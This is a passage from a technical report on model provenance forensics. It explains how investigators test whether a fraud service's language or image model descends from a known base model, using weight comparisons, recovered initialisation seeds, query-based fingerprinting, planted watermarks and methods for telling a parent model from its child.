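Some of these signals are stronger evidence of copying than others. The last one most directly measures whether two models share inherited weights. Embedding lengths reflect word frequencies, so two developers who trained on similar text could end up with similar lengths without sharing any weights.

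The tool combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1, and Cisco's benchmark treats 0.70 or more as a match. If the tool can't calculate a signal, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it omits it and gives the others more influence. Two pairs of models can get the same score from different evidence, so an investigator should check the individual signals as well as the score.

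Cisco left tokenizers out of the score because models can share a tokenizer without sharing weights, as StableLM and Pythia do with the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. The tool can still report a match from architecture records alone, so an investigator looking for evidence of copied weights also needs to run the weight comparison.

Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. The tool misclassified four pairs, all involving drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or replacing the whole vocabulary before further training. It correctly identified all the ordinary fine-tunes and quantized copies, as well as derivatives that another organisation had released under a new name. It also correctly classified OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated.

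The four errors appear to be missed relationships. If so, the tool found 51 of 55 related pairs and made no false matches among 56 unrelated ones. But 56 pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare. Even if the true rate were 5%, a test this size would have about a 6% chance of finding none. A scan of 150 unrelated base models at a 5% rate would produce seven or eight false matches. Cisco also chose the test pairs itself and decided by experiment how much each signal should count. If it used some of the same pairs to tune the tool and to test it, the tool would probably do worse on new models.

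The score is therefore best used to narrow the search. If a scan of the fraud service's model gave a high score for one base model, the investigator could then run the independence tests on that pair to estimate how easily the match could arise by chance.

### Traces of the starting weights

All these methods compare finished models. Investigators can sometimes also work out part of the random starting weights from which a base model and its modified versions descend.

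A pseudorandom number generator normally calculates a model's starting weights from a seed, so they aren't truly random. The same seed gives the same weights if the software, architecture and relevant hardware settings are also the same. Training then alters most weights, but a few hardly change. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) describes one example, the weights for reserved tokens that never occur in the training text. Many other weights keep a faint correlation with their starting values.

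Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used these remnants in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study from Unemployment Labs published on 12 November 2026. The study was mainly about whether Chinese companies had used NVIDIA chips that the US restricts, but its method is also relevant to tracing a model's ancestry.

A graphics chip generates starting weights in many parallel threads. Each thread produces its own sequence of values from the seed, and the number of threads determines where those values end up in the model. NVIDIA's older Hopper chips use 270,336 threads for a large enough task. The newer Blackwell chips use 303,104 or 311,296, depending on the version. For each model, DePue searched for the combination of seed and thread layout that best reproduced the surviving traces, then checked that combination on weights he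 had kept out of the search.

The search covered about six trillion combinations, so some would fit quite well by chance. Unemployment Labs measures the fit in sigma, the number of standard deviations above the average for random numbers. The highest of N random scores on a bell curve will on average be no more than √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 for six trillion. Unemployment Labs expected chance to produce a maximum of about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six main models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test it reports reached 20.

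Coincidence is unlikely to explain these figures if the random scores behave as expected. Two further checks don't depend on that assumption. First, the method gave the right type of hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Second, DePue generated starting weights on real chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that he used a Blackwell B300 to reproduce 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99. In 445 of those rows, every bit matched. An older H100 chip did not reproduce them. On another Blackwell chip, he reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

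DePue carried out these checks himself. He published code and selected weights so that others could repeat some of them, but Jones (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* that releasing code is not independent replication. Four days after the study appeared, Antipov reported that nobody had yet independently confirmed all its findings.

Much of the remaining doubt is about the hardware. A specially configured AMD chip can produce the same layout, and DePue could rule this out for only one of the six models. A developer might also generate the starting weights on one type of chip and train on another. Neither possibility matters much for ancestry, which depends on the starting weights rather than the hardware.

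### What a shared seed shows

Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K3.1-Pro, released in November 2026, started from the same seed as Kimi K3, released in July. It suggests that K3.1-Pro may be a checkpoint of K3 with further post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape a model's behaviour.

That explanation is plausible, but the shared seed doesn't prove it. Moonshot could have made K3.1-Pro from K3, or made both from an earlier checkpoint. It could also have reused its training program, including the seed, for a completely new run. Of these three cases, Zhu and colleagues' definition and Cisco's differ only on the last.

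The independence tests can't reliably show whether one model is a later version of the other or the two were trained separately from the same seed, because separate runs from the same starting weights may keep corresponding units in the same positions. A better approach would be to estimate the starting weights from the seed and subtract them from both models, as an investigator might subtract a shared base model from two fine-tunes. The remaining changes should be nearly the same if one model is a later version of the other. They should differ more if the runs were separate, although similar training data could still make them partly alike. The investigator would need controls, ideally pairs of models deliberately trained separately from the same seed.

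Two companies could use the same seed without any contact, because programmers often choose memorable values such as 42 or keep the software's default. If their architectures or software differed, the same seed would not give them the same starting weights. A shared seed is stronger evidence of a common origin when the number is unusual and when the surviving weights match directly.

If the fraud service's model had clear traces of one seed throughout and a suspected base model had clear traces of another, the suspected model would probably not be its source. But the investigator would have to check more than one part, because a developer who adds a new component has to give it its own starting weights, so one model can carry traces of several starts. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code was built on older weights from Hopper chips but contained a small part that matched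 Blackwell.

*SeedPrints* (2025) presents another way to identify the starting weights a model was trained from. Before training, a model with random weights favours some tokens over others. The researchers found that these preferences depend on the starting weights and remain measurable throughout training. In experiments with models similar to Llama and Qwen, they could distinguish models that differed only in their random seeds. *SeedPrints* reports that earlier fingerprinting methods are unreliable during pretraining because the traits they measure emerge only after substantial training.

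Unlike the other weight comparisons, recovering a seed doesn't require a copy of the base model. If researchers had recorded the seeds and surviving starting weights of known models, an investigator could check the fraud service's model against those records even after a developer had withdrawn the original. The investigator still couldn't tell from a match which of the models with those starting weights was the direct parent.

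## Testing a model through its answers

An investigator who has not seized the fraud service's server can only query its model. The operator may add hidden instructions to each prompt or limit the number of queries. The investigator can still download the suspected base models, run them as often as needed and compare their answers with the service's.

### Counting matching next words

The test by Nikolić and colleagues relies on fine-tuning leaving many of a model's word choices unchanged. The investigator sends the same unfinished sentences to both models and compares only the first token of each answer.

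The prompts must be sentence fragments with many plausible continuations. Almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt doesn't show that two models are related. "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" could continue with "manuscript", "pages", "bones" or many other words, and unrelated models will often choose different ones. The researchers had five popular language models write such fragments, each 5 to 20 words long.

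If the investigator sends T prompts, the similarity between the suspected base model f and the service's model g is

μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same next token) / T.

If the service's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the investigator can repeat each prompt and use the most frequent token.

No fixed value of μ indicates a match, because heavy fine-tuning lowers it and the habits of ordinary English raise it. The investigator therefore also measures how often g agrees with several control models, which should resemble f in purpose and ability but not be ancestors of g. For each control model, with similarity μᵢ, the null hypothesis is that g agrees with f no more often than with the control, or μ ≤ μᵢ. The usual test for comparing two proportions calculates

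z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/T),

where p̄ is the average of μ and μᵢ, and converts z into a p-value.

Suppose the investigator sends 1,000 prompts, and the service's model gives the same next token as the suspected base model on 520 of them. The table shows invented results for three control models.

| Control model | Matches with the service's model | z | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
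| A | 380 | 6.29 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0167 |
| B | 410 | 4.93 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 |
| C | 465 | 2.46 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The cut-offs differ because running several tests increases the chance that at least one will succeed by luck. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with α/m, α/(m − 1) and so on up to α, the overall error rate, which they set at 0.05. All three p-values in the example are below their cut-offs, so the result is a match. A single failure would have prevented a match, so the result usually depends on the closest control model.

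If control C had matched on 490 prompts instead of 465, its p-value would have been 0.09 and the test would have reported no match. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value would have fallen to 0.01 and the test would have reported a match again. More prompts make smaller differences statistically significant, whether or not those differences come from ancestry.

If the investigator has no particular base model in mind, a second version of the test finds the model most similar to g among all the candidates and controls. If that model is a candidate, the test checks whether it is significantly more similar to g than every other model is.

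### How accurate the test is

Nikolić and colleagues assembled two benchmarks from more than 600 popular models on Hugging Face. The first contains 10 pretrained models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters and 10 fine-tunes of each. The second covers smaller models and includes 57 pretrained models, 383 parent-child pairs and 148 models with no known relatives in the collection. The table shows the results of using the test to identify a model's parent.

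| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was between 90% and 95% and recall between 80% and 90%. As in the invented example, extra prompts let the test detect weaker resemblances, which raised recall but also produced more false matches.

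When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, precision rose to almost 100%, because a wrong match counted as a mistake only if it was to the named model. However, they chose the wrong parents at random. A real investigator usually has a reason to suspect a model, often that its answers look similar, so false matches would probably be more common in practice. The labels are also imperfect, since some in the second benchmark came from model names, descriptions or similar weights rather than from an uploader's statement.

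Accuracy also depends on the control models. With only four control models, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second, which includes models for medicine and programming. A few general-purpose control models set too low a baseline for a specialised model.

A paid service may charge for each query, and its operator may notice thousands of odd sentence fragments. Nikolić and colleagues used fewer fragments by choosing those on which the known models disagree most. Agreement between the two most similar pretrained models fell from 64% to 16% on these fragments, so each one was better at distinguishing the models. About 500 selected fragments worked as well as 3,000 random ones, but the test's statistical guarantees no longer strictly apply when the fragments are selected this way.

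*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test on its own collection of 16 model families, using 160 related pairs, each consisting of a base model and one of its derivatives, and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test found 146 of the related pairs, missed 14 and made one false match, giving a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 91.25%. This is encouraging because a different research team ran the test and had no stake in its success. But the unrelated pairs apparently matched each derivative with the base models of the 15 other families, so the result doesn't show how well the test can tell apart close relatives within one family. Precision would also be lower if related pairs were much rarer, as they would be across a whole platform.

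### Why raw similarity misleads

Two models can give similar answers without one being derived from the other. In the second benchmark, the large and medium versions of GPT-2 gave the same next token on 64% of random prompts, compared with an average of 33% for all pairs of pretrained models. Two separately trained medical models might also agree often because both learned the same specialised vocabulary.

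Conversely, an unrelated model can resemble a base model more closely than the base model's own derivative does. Zhu and colleagues found that Amber was more similar to Llama 2 than Code Llama was, although only Code Llama is derived from Llama 2. Such cases are a minority. With 3,000 prompts, Nikolić and colleagues found that the true parent was the most similar model for 93% of the derivatives in the first benchmark and 89% in the second. For the rest, another model was closer, and more prompts would mostly have confirmed the wrong answer.

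The 0.05 error rate therefore accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. A low p-value shows that the service's model agrees with the suspected base more than with the control models. Whether this greater agreement is evidence that the model descends from that base depends on how well the investigator chose the controls.

### Shared mistakes

The wording around a prompt matters too. A model that has only been pretrained continues raw text, while a chat model normally receives each prompt inside a template that marks who is speaking. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested how much this affects the comparison by running the next-token test on 56 public models, each with the prompt format its publisher recommends.

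Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The next-token test had an AUC of only 0.556, but this rose to 0.988 when every model received raw text, because the difference in format had hidden most of the resemblance. Operators of paid services usually apply a chat template that customers can't switch off, so the investigator should compare the service with the chat version of a suspected base model. Even then, the AUC was only 0.722.

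Zhang and colleagues' own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions, so a model's phrasing doesn't matter. They define a decision region as all the questions for which a model chooses a particular option. A derivative should inherit much of its parent's arrangement of regions.

Most questions reveal little about ancestry because capable models tend to choose the correct option. Stemma therefore looks for questions that the suspected base model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The name comes from stemmatics, the study of how manuscripts descend from one another, which relies on variants that copyists passed on. The method has four steps:

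1. Put 3,000 questions from a public test of general knowledge to the base model. Ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once as A, B, C and D.
2. Keep the questions on which the model consistently chooses the same wrong option, and prefers it by a wide margin.
3. Discard questions on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake, and choose the best 40 of those left.
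4. Put these 40 questions to the suspect model, again in four orders, and calculate the share of the 160 answers that match the base model's.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of selecting questions with Qwen-2.5-7B as the base model. On 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned derivative chose the same option as the base model 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B, which they class as unrelated, did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the derivative matched the base model 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

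The main experiment used 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, with derivatives made by fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation. A second experiment varied how the operator ran the model, for example by adding hidden instructions or letting it consult documents. The table also shows the share of related pairs each method found at a threshold that allowed false matches on 1% of unrelated pairs.

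| Conditions | Stemma, AUC | Stemma, related pairs found | Next-token test, AUC | Next-token test, related pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended prompt formats | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| Varied hidden instructions and settings | 0.995 | 93.5% | 0.570 | 22.6% |
| Raw text for every model | 0.965 | 89.8% | 0.988 | At most 81.6% |

Stemma is therefore better suited to a paid service, where the investigator doesn't control the format. The 1% false-match rate is a rough estimate, since it represents about seven of 672 pairs, and many of those pairs share a model. Two derivatives of one base model also count as related in this experiment, so a high score can't identify the parent. Stemma works only if the suspect model can answer multiple-choice questions reliably. The questions are also public, so an operator who knew about the method could train the model to answer them differently.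 Zhang and colleagues advise against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, which searches for prompts that make a base model narrowly prefer one randomly chosen word over another. These preferences tend to be specific to one base model, so a suspect model that shares many of them probably descends from it. The researchers tested LLMPrint with five base models, 463 further-trained derivatives and 230 quantized ones, and report high detection rates with almost no false matches. Most of the derivatives it missed had become noticeably worse at standard benchmarks.

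In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, however, LLMPrint had an AUC of 0.516, hardly better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues developed Stemma, a competing method, and may have configured LLMPrint less well than its own developers would. But the next-token test also did far worse under the same conditions, so a method's published accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works on a service that formats prompts differently.

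### Several possible ancestors

A test that reports only the closest model misses a merged model's other parents and any earlier ancestors, but testing every candidate separately produces more false matches as the list of candidates grows.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors. It measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's, comparing either next tokens or the meaning of whole responses. To test the null hypothesis that all the candidates are equally distant, it shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times, separately for each prompt. If the closest candidate's lead is larger than shuffling would normally produce, the method adds that candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate is significantly closer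 than the others.

Suppose five candidates disagree with the fraud service's model on 45%, 54%, 67%, 68% and 68% of prompts. The first clearly stands out, so the method sets it aside. The second then stands out among the remaining four. If the differences among the last three could be due to chance, the method stops and reports the first two, which might be a parent and a grandparent.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor on the candidate list with a probability of at least 1 − α. If M* is the set of true ancestors and M̂ is the reported set, the guarantee is

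P(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee limits the risk of missing an ancestor but not the number of unrelated models in the set, so a method that always reported every candidate would also satisfy it. Qiu and colleagues also show that their method recovers exactly the true ancestors if each one is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate. This condition can fail, since the true parent isn't always the closest model.

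The sets were small in practice. The researchers tested cases with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, using a collection of 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With α at 0.05, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had an average of 2.1 members. Most of the experiments used 100,000 prompts. When there was one ancestor, about 15,000 were enough to reach the guaranteed rate, which is still several times as many as the next-token test needs.

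Qiu and colleagues also propose using the first p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score" for a developer accused of copying. The score averaged more than 0.85 when none of the candidates was an ancestor and nearly zero when at least one was. A high score supports the developer's denial only for the candidates tested, because it would be just as high if the true parent were not among them.

### Image generators

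Image generators don't produce a next token to compare, and two pictures from the same model and prompt can differ in every pixel. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (USENIX Security conference, 2026), Ha, Ding and colleagues compare collections of pictures instead. They send detailed prompts to the suspect model and use a general-purpose image-recognition system to convert each picture into a list of visual features. They then compare the distribution of these features with those from a pool of known base models.

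Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. A hypothesis test then decides whether the suspect is a fine-tune and, if so, which base model it probably came from.

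Ha and colleagues tested seven widely used image generators and many fine-tunes of them. They report high accuracy, even after edits to the pictures or slight changes to the weights, and they also traced models from popular online platforms. A test like this could help the victim of an abusive image service if investigators can generate new pictures with that service. The test compares many pictures, so a single image found online would not be enough.

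*CSF* (2026) presents another query-based test for image generators and compares derivatives with six base models. In one set of results, two derivatives of the generator Flux each scored 0.857 for Flux and 0.143 for every other base. Version 1.2 of Stable Diffusion had a less clear result, scoring 0.571 for version 1.5 and 0.429 for the later SDXL. Related generations of one product line are again the hardest to separate.

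### Marks planted before release

All these methods use fingerprints that nobody deliberately put in the model. A developer can also plant a mark in a model before release and look for it later in suspected copies.

The simplest planted marks are trigger-and-response pairs. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a particular question, then asks a suspect model that question. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested two such schemes. One uses eight triggers and a single response, all random strings. The other teaches the model up to 1,024 specific inaccurate answers to ordinary questions. A match is strong evidence because an unmarked model would hardly ever produce the expected responses.

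These marks are fragile. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned three marked models in six ways each and checked each result five times. Each scheme was detected in all five checks in only one of the 18 cases. A short hidden instruction naming the company that runs the service also stopped the second scheme from working on two of the three models.

Their alternative is a statistical mark that appears only when the model writes about a chosen subject or in a chosen language, which was French in their main experiments. Before each new token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red". The developer trains the model to choose green tokens slightly more often when it writes in French and to behave as it did before otherwise. Someone with the key can detect the mark by counting green tokens, while the French still looks normal to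 a reader.

If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of n tokens has a green share of γ̂, the basic test statistic is

z = (γ̂ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 52% of the tokens in an answer are green. For a 200-token answer, z is 0.57, which is unremarkable. For 10,000 tokens from many answers, the same 52% gives a z of 4, which an unmarked model would reach about three times in 100,000. An investigator who can collect enough text can therefore detect a weak signal.

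Gloaguen and colleagues tested for the mark with 1,000 French prompts and answers of up to 200 tokens, at an estimated cost of $0.20. They detected it every time in all 18 fine-tuning cases. They also detected it after quantization and pruning, after another model had paraphrased the answers, and after further training on French conversations. Average benchmark scores fell by no more than one percentage point. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the mark's reliability depends partly on keeping the chosen subject secret. Ordinary fine-tuning also differs from deliberate safeguard removal.

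Neither kind of mark records who worked on a model after its release. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) lets each contributor in a chain of derivatives add a mark without erasing the earlier ones. Checking a mark requires access to the weights, so the method would work on a model found on a seized server but not on one available only through a website.

A contributor's secret key selects groups of weights and gives each weight a plus or minus sign. Each group stores one bit, which is 1 if the signed sum of its weights is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.08, 0.05 and 0.10, with the signs +, −, − and +. The signed sum is

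0.12 + 0.08 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25,

so the group stores a 1. To store a 0 with a safety margin of 0.05, the contributor must lower the sum by 0.30, which means moving each weight by 0.075. Real groups are much larger, so each weight needs to move much less. Later fine-tuning may change individual weights without changing the sign of the total.

The researchers fine-tuned small models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, three times in succession. The original developer and three later contributors each added a 32-bit mark, and all four marks remained fully readable at every stage. In a separate test, one model held the marks of 12 contributors. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left more than 90% of the marks' bits correct, and fine-tuning with an extremely high learning rate left 78% correct.

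LineageMark accepts a claim if at least 75% of the bits match. With 32 bits, random guessing would reach that level about 0.35% of the time. In 200 trials with invalid keys, the method made one false match, or 0.5%. An earlier marking method made 176 false matches with the same threshold. The mark doesn't reveal the order of contributions, and someone who removes a model's safeguards has no reason to sign the result. But earlier contributors' marks could still be readable, which would narrow down where the altered model came from.

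Because a planted mark's key is random, the developer can calculate how often an unmarked model would pass the test by chance, without finding the control models that an unplanned fingerprint requires. But the developer must plant the mark before release, because nobody can add one to copies that people have already downloaded. An unplanned fingerprint can still identify open-weight models released without a mark, provided that somebody has kept a copy of the original for comparison.

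A mark also doesn't prove ownership on its own, because somebody could plant one in another developer's model and then claim the model as their own, as Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who relies on a mark therefore needs other records, such as computing logs, and ideally proof that the mark existed before the disputed model appeared.

### Answers that depend on the conversation

A model's writing can also pick up fingerprints from another model's text. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied resellers that offer access to an expensive model but secretly switch to a cheaper one partway through a conversation. The cheaper model receives the earlier messages as context and begins to imitate their style.

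Tian trained a classifier to recognise models from their text and set it to wrongly flag about 5% of genuine answers. When DeepSeek's model ran a whole conversation, the classifier flagged 97% of its answers as not coming from Claude Sonnet, the model the customer had paid for. When DeepSeek's model took over after four turns by Sonnet, the share flagged fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, it fell from 87% to 54%.

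The cheaper models were picking up style rather than copying phrases. When Tian had the earlier messages rewritten in the style of a third model, the continuation shifted towards that model. The effect was still present six turns after the switch.

This affects the evidence an investigator can use, even though it concerns which model is answering rather than which model it descends from. Suppose a victim of the fraud service provides a long chat log. If the operator switched models during the conversation, the later messages might still carry the earlier model's style. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found long conversations harder to classify. In 700 conversations of 24 turns between a Qwen model and GPT-4.1 nano, the AUC for telling the two apart fell from 0.880 for the opening three turns to 0.775 for excerpts that extended past the sixth turn. Combining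 the results from several later excerpts raised it to 0.818.

Long conversations can also cause the opposite mistake, because a model's own answers change. When Tian asked Google's Gemma for a random digit, it answered 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases late in a long one. A test based on such random choices, with a threshold set on fresh conversations, wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them.

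Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the claimed model the same conversation history as the service. At each turn, the investigator collects several answers from the claimed model and ranks the service's answer among them by how typical it is. With four comparison answers, a genuine answer would rank last by chance one time in five, and would rank last in four successive turns one time in 625. In tests on two closed models, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine conversations and detected 81% of conversations with a substitute model after four turns.

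LINEUP can't establish ancestry, because a fine-tuned derivative's answers may also stand out from its parent's. But the same precaution applies to tests of origin. The investigator should send each test prompt in a new conversation, or give the suspect and all the comparison models the same history. A service's hidden instructions are also part of the history, and they are harder to allow for because the investigator can't see them.

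## Telling the parent from the child

Suppose a weight comparison links the fraud service's model to a well-known family of open-weight models, whose developer published a raw checkpoint straight from pretraining and a later checkpoint with safety fine-tuning. The service's model answers every request. Somebody may have removed the safeguards from the safety-trained checkpoint, or may have started from the raw checkpoint, which had never been trained to refuse, and taught it to hold a conversation without adding any safety training. In the second case nobody removed any safeguards, which may change who is responsible for what.

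The investigator needs to know which of the two checkpoints the service's model was made from. A test of whether two models are related can't show this, because the service's model is related to both.

### Why most scores have no direction

Most similarity scores stay the same when the two models are swapped. Cosine similarity does because it adds up the products aᵢbᵢ, which equal bᵢaᵢ. The distance between the models and the number of prompts on which they agree are also the same in either order. A high score therefore can't show which model came first.

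Upload dates can often show which of two related models is the parent. Horwitz and colleagues examined more than 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face, and in 99.73% of them the model uploaded earlier was higher in the family tree. But a file on a seized server may have no reliable date. Dates also don't show whether the parent was the raw or the safety-trained version of a model, because developers often release both together, before outsiders modify either.

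### Measuring each model separately

One way to tell which of two related models is the parent is to find a number that training always changes in the same direction. If fine-tuning raises it, the model with the lower value should be the parent.

Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, tell parent from child using the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They prove that the norm grows during training, under simplifying assumptions that suit very wide networks, and test it on 366 Stable Diffusion models and 95 Llama models. It correctly identified the parent in 95% to 97% of the Stable Diffusion pairs and 89% of the Llama 2 pairs, but in only 58% of the Llama 3 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network they trained on known pairs did better, identifying the parent in 92% of the Llama 2 pairs and 80% of the Llama 3 pairs. Their earlier paper, *Neural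 Lineage* (2024), addressed an easier problem, in which the investigator already knows which model is the child and picks its parent from a list.

MoTHer, the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, uses kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie very far from the average. For weights w with average μ, it is

E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where E means the average over all the weights in a layer. The researchers found that kurtosis rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning. Among fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis should therefore be the parent. MoTHer combines this with the distances between models to find the most plausible family tree. In a test on image-recognition models with ordinary fine-tuning, it reconstructed three of five trees perfectly and got 85% of the links right in the other two.

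MoTHer's user must specify in advance whether each model came from general training or from specialisation, because the rule for telling parent from child reverses between the two. When the researchers labelled successive versions of Stable Diffusion as general training, the method got all but one of the links right. The correct label is less obvious for a chat model, since its developer may have mixed safety training with further general training. A wrong label could make the method mistake the parent for the child.

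### Adding a third model

Li and colleagues use a third member of the family, which they call a witness, to work out which of two candidates is the parent. Their method, Witness Overlap, starts at each candidate in turn and compares the direction of change towards the other candidate with that towards the witness.

Imagine models with only two weights. The parent's weights are (5, 5). Fine-tuning moved one child to (8, 5) and another to (5, 8), so the two updates are equally large and unrelated. The investigator wants to tell the parent from the first child, using the second child as the witness.

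| Starting point | Change to the other candidate | Change to the witness | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| First child | (−3, 0) | (−3, 3) | 0.71 |

The cosine is higher at the child because both routes from it begin by reversing its own training. The routes from the parent don't share this step, so they diverge. The rule is therefore to choose the candidate with the lower cosine as the parent.

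Real updates are rarely equal in size or completely unrelated. Let ρ be the cosine between the child's update and the witness's update, and let λ be the length of the child's update divided by the length of the witness's. The cosine measured from the parent is ρ, and the cosine measured from the child is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

With ρ = 0 and λ = 1, these are the 0 and 0.71 of the example. Li and colleagues prove that the cosine is higher at the child, so that the rule gives the right answer, exactly when

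ρ < λ/2.

Geometrically, this condition means that the rule works when the witness is closer to the parent than to the child, because the three models form a triangle and a triangle's larger angle lies opposite its longer side. The rule fails if the child and the witness were trained so similarly that they ended up close together. It can also fail if the child barely changed. When the child's update is a hundredth as long as the witness's, even a ρ of 0.006 is too high.

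Li and colleagues calculate the cosine for each grid of weights and average the results, so the triangle is only an approximate guide. A second version of the test compares only the 16 strongest directions within each change.

### How well the witness test works

The main experiment used 176 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, in 16 families with one base model each. Of the 160 derivatives, 130 came from ordinary fine-tuning on examples and 30 from training on preferences or rewards, which developers also use to teach refusals. Li and colleagues ran the norm and kurtosis rules on the same models.

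| Method | Direction, ordinary fine-tunes | Direction, preference or reward training | Direction, all | Base model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, whole change | 96.2% | 91.4% | 95.3% | 15 of 16 |
| Witness Overlap, strongest directions | 95.2% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 16 of 16 |
| Norm | 79.2% | 66.7% | 76.9% | 3 of 16 |
| Kurtosis | 79.2% | 53.3% | 74.4% | 3 of 16 |

The direction figures for Witness Overlap are for a single witness. Averaging over all available witnesses raised them to 99.4% for the whole change and 100% for the strongest directions. The condition nearly always held because the updates in these families were almost unrelated, with a median ρ of about 0.0006.

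Kurtosis did little better than guessing on models trained with preferences or rewards, the group most relevant to safety training. A much simpler rule, choosing the model with the smallest average distance to the rest of its family, found 13 of the 16 base models. Much of the evidence that a model is the base therefore comes from its central position among its descendants.

With one witness, the whole-change version made 73 errors in 1,542 decisions. Nearly half were in one family of very small models. Six came from three fine-tunes of one Qwen model whose updates had a ρ of at least 0.9999, probably because their makers followed the same recipe. Many others involved a child that had hardly changed. An investigator can guard against both problems by using several witnesses from different makers.

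Li and colleagues also pruned GPT-2 models by setting their smallest weights to zero. The table shows how often the test, using one witness, then got the direction right.

| Share of weights removed | Child pruned, whole change | All descendants pruned, whole change | All descendants pruned, strongest directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 84.4% | 53.3% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 80.0% | 17.8% | 41.1% |
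| 50% | 80.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

An accuracy of 17.8% is far worse than guessing, so heavy pruning of all the descendants usually reverses the answer. This is probably because pruning removes mostly the same small weights from every descendant, so their updates have a large part in common and ρ rises. Adding witnesses doesn't help, because they all share the same distortion. But when only the child was pruned, averaging over all the witnesses brought the accuracy back to 100%.

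When Li and colleagues added random noise ten times as large as the child's own update, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 100% for GPT-2 and from 96.4% to 100% for TinyLlama. The noise made the child's update longer in a direction unrelated to the witness, which increased λ. This shows that random changes to a child don't hide which model is the parent, but Li and colleagues did not test changes designed to mislead the test.

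A more basic weakness is that the answers treated as correct came from what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face. Some uploaders may have named the raw checkpoint when they had started from the safety-trained release.

Almost all the pairs also consisted of a base model and a direct derivative, which is a simpler case than a family with several generations. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models three times in succession and recovered the right order in all five chains. But they specified the base model in advance and knew that the models formed a single chain. An investigator usually wouldn't have that information.

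### Following what fine-tuning changed

Two other methods use the effects of fine-tuning on a model's behaviour. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2026) presents a way to check whether a claimed parent is genuine. Its premise is that a child keeps some of its parent's knowledge and loses the rest, so the kept and lost knowledge together should add up to the parent's knowledge.

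To represent the loss, they build an "evolution model" with the weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C,

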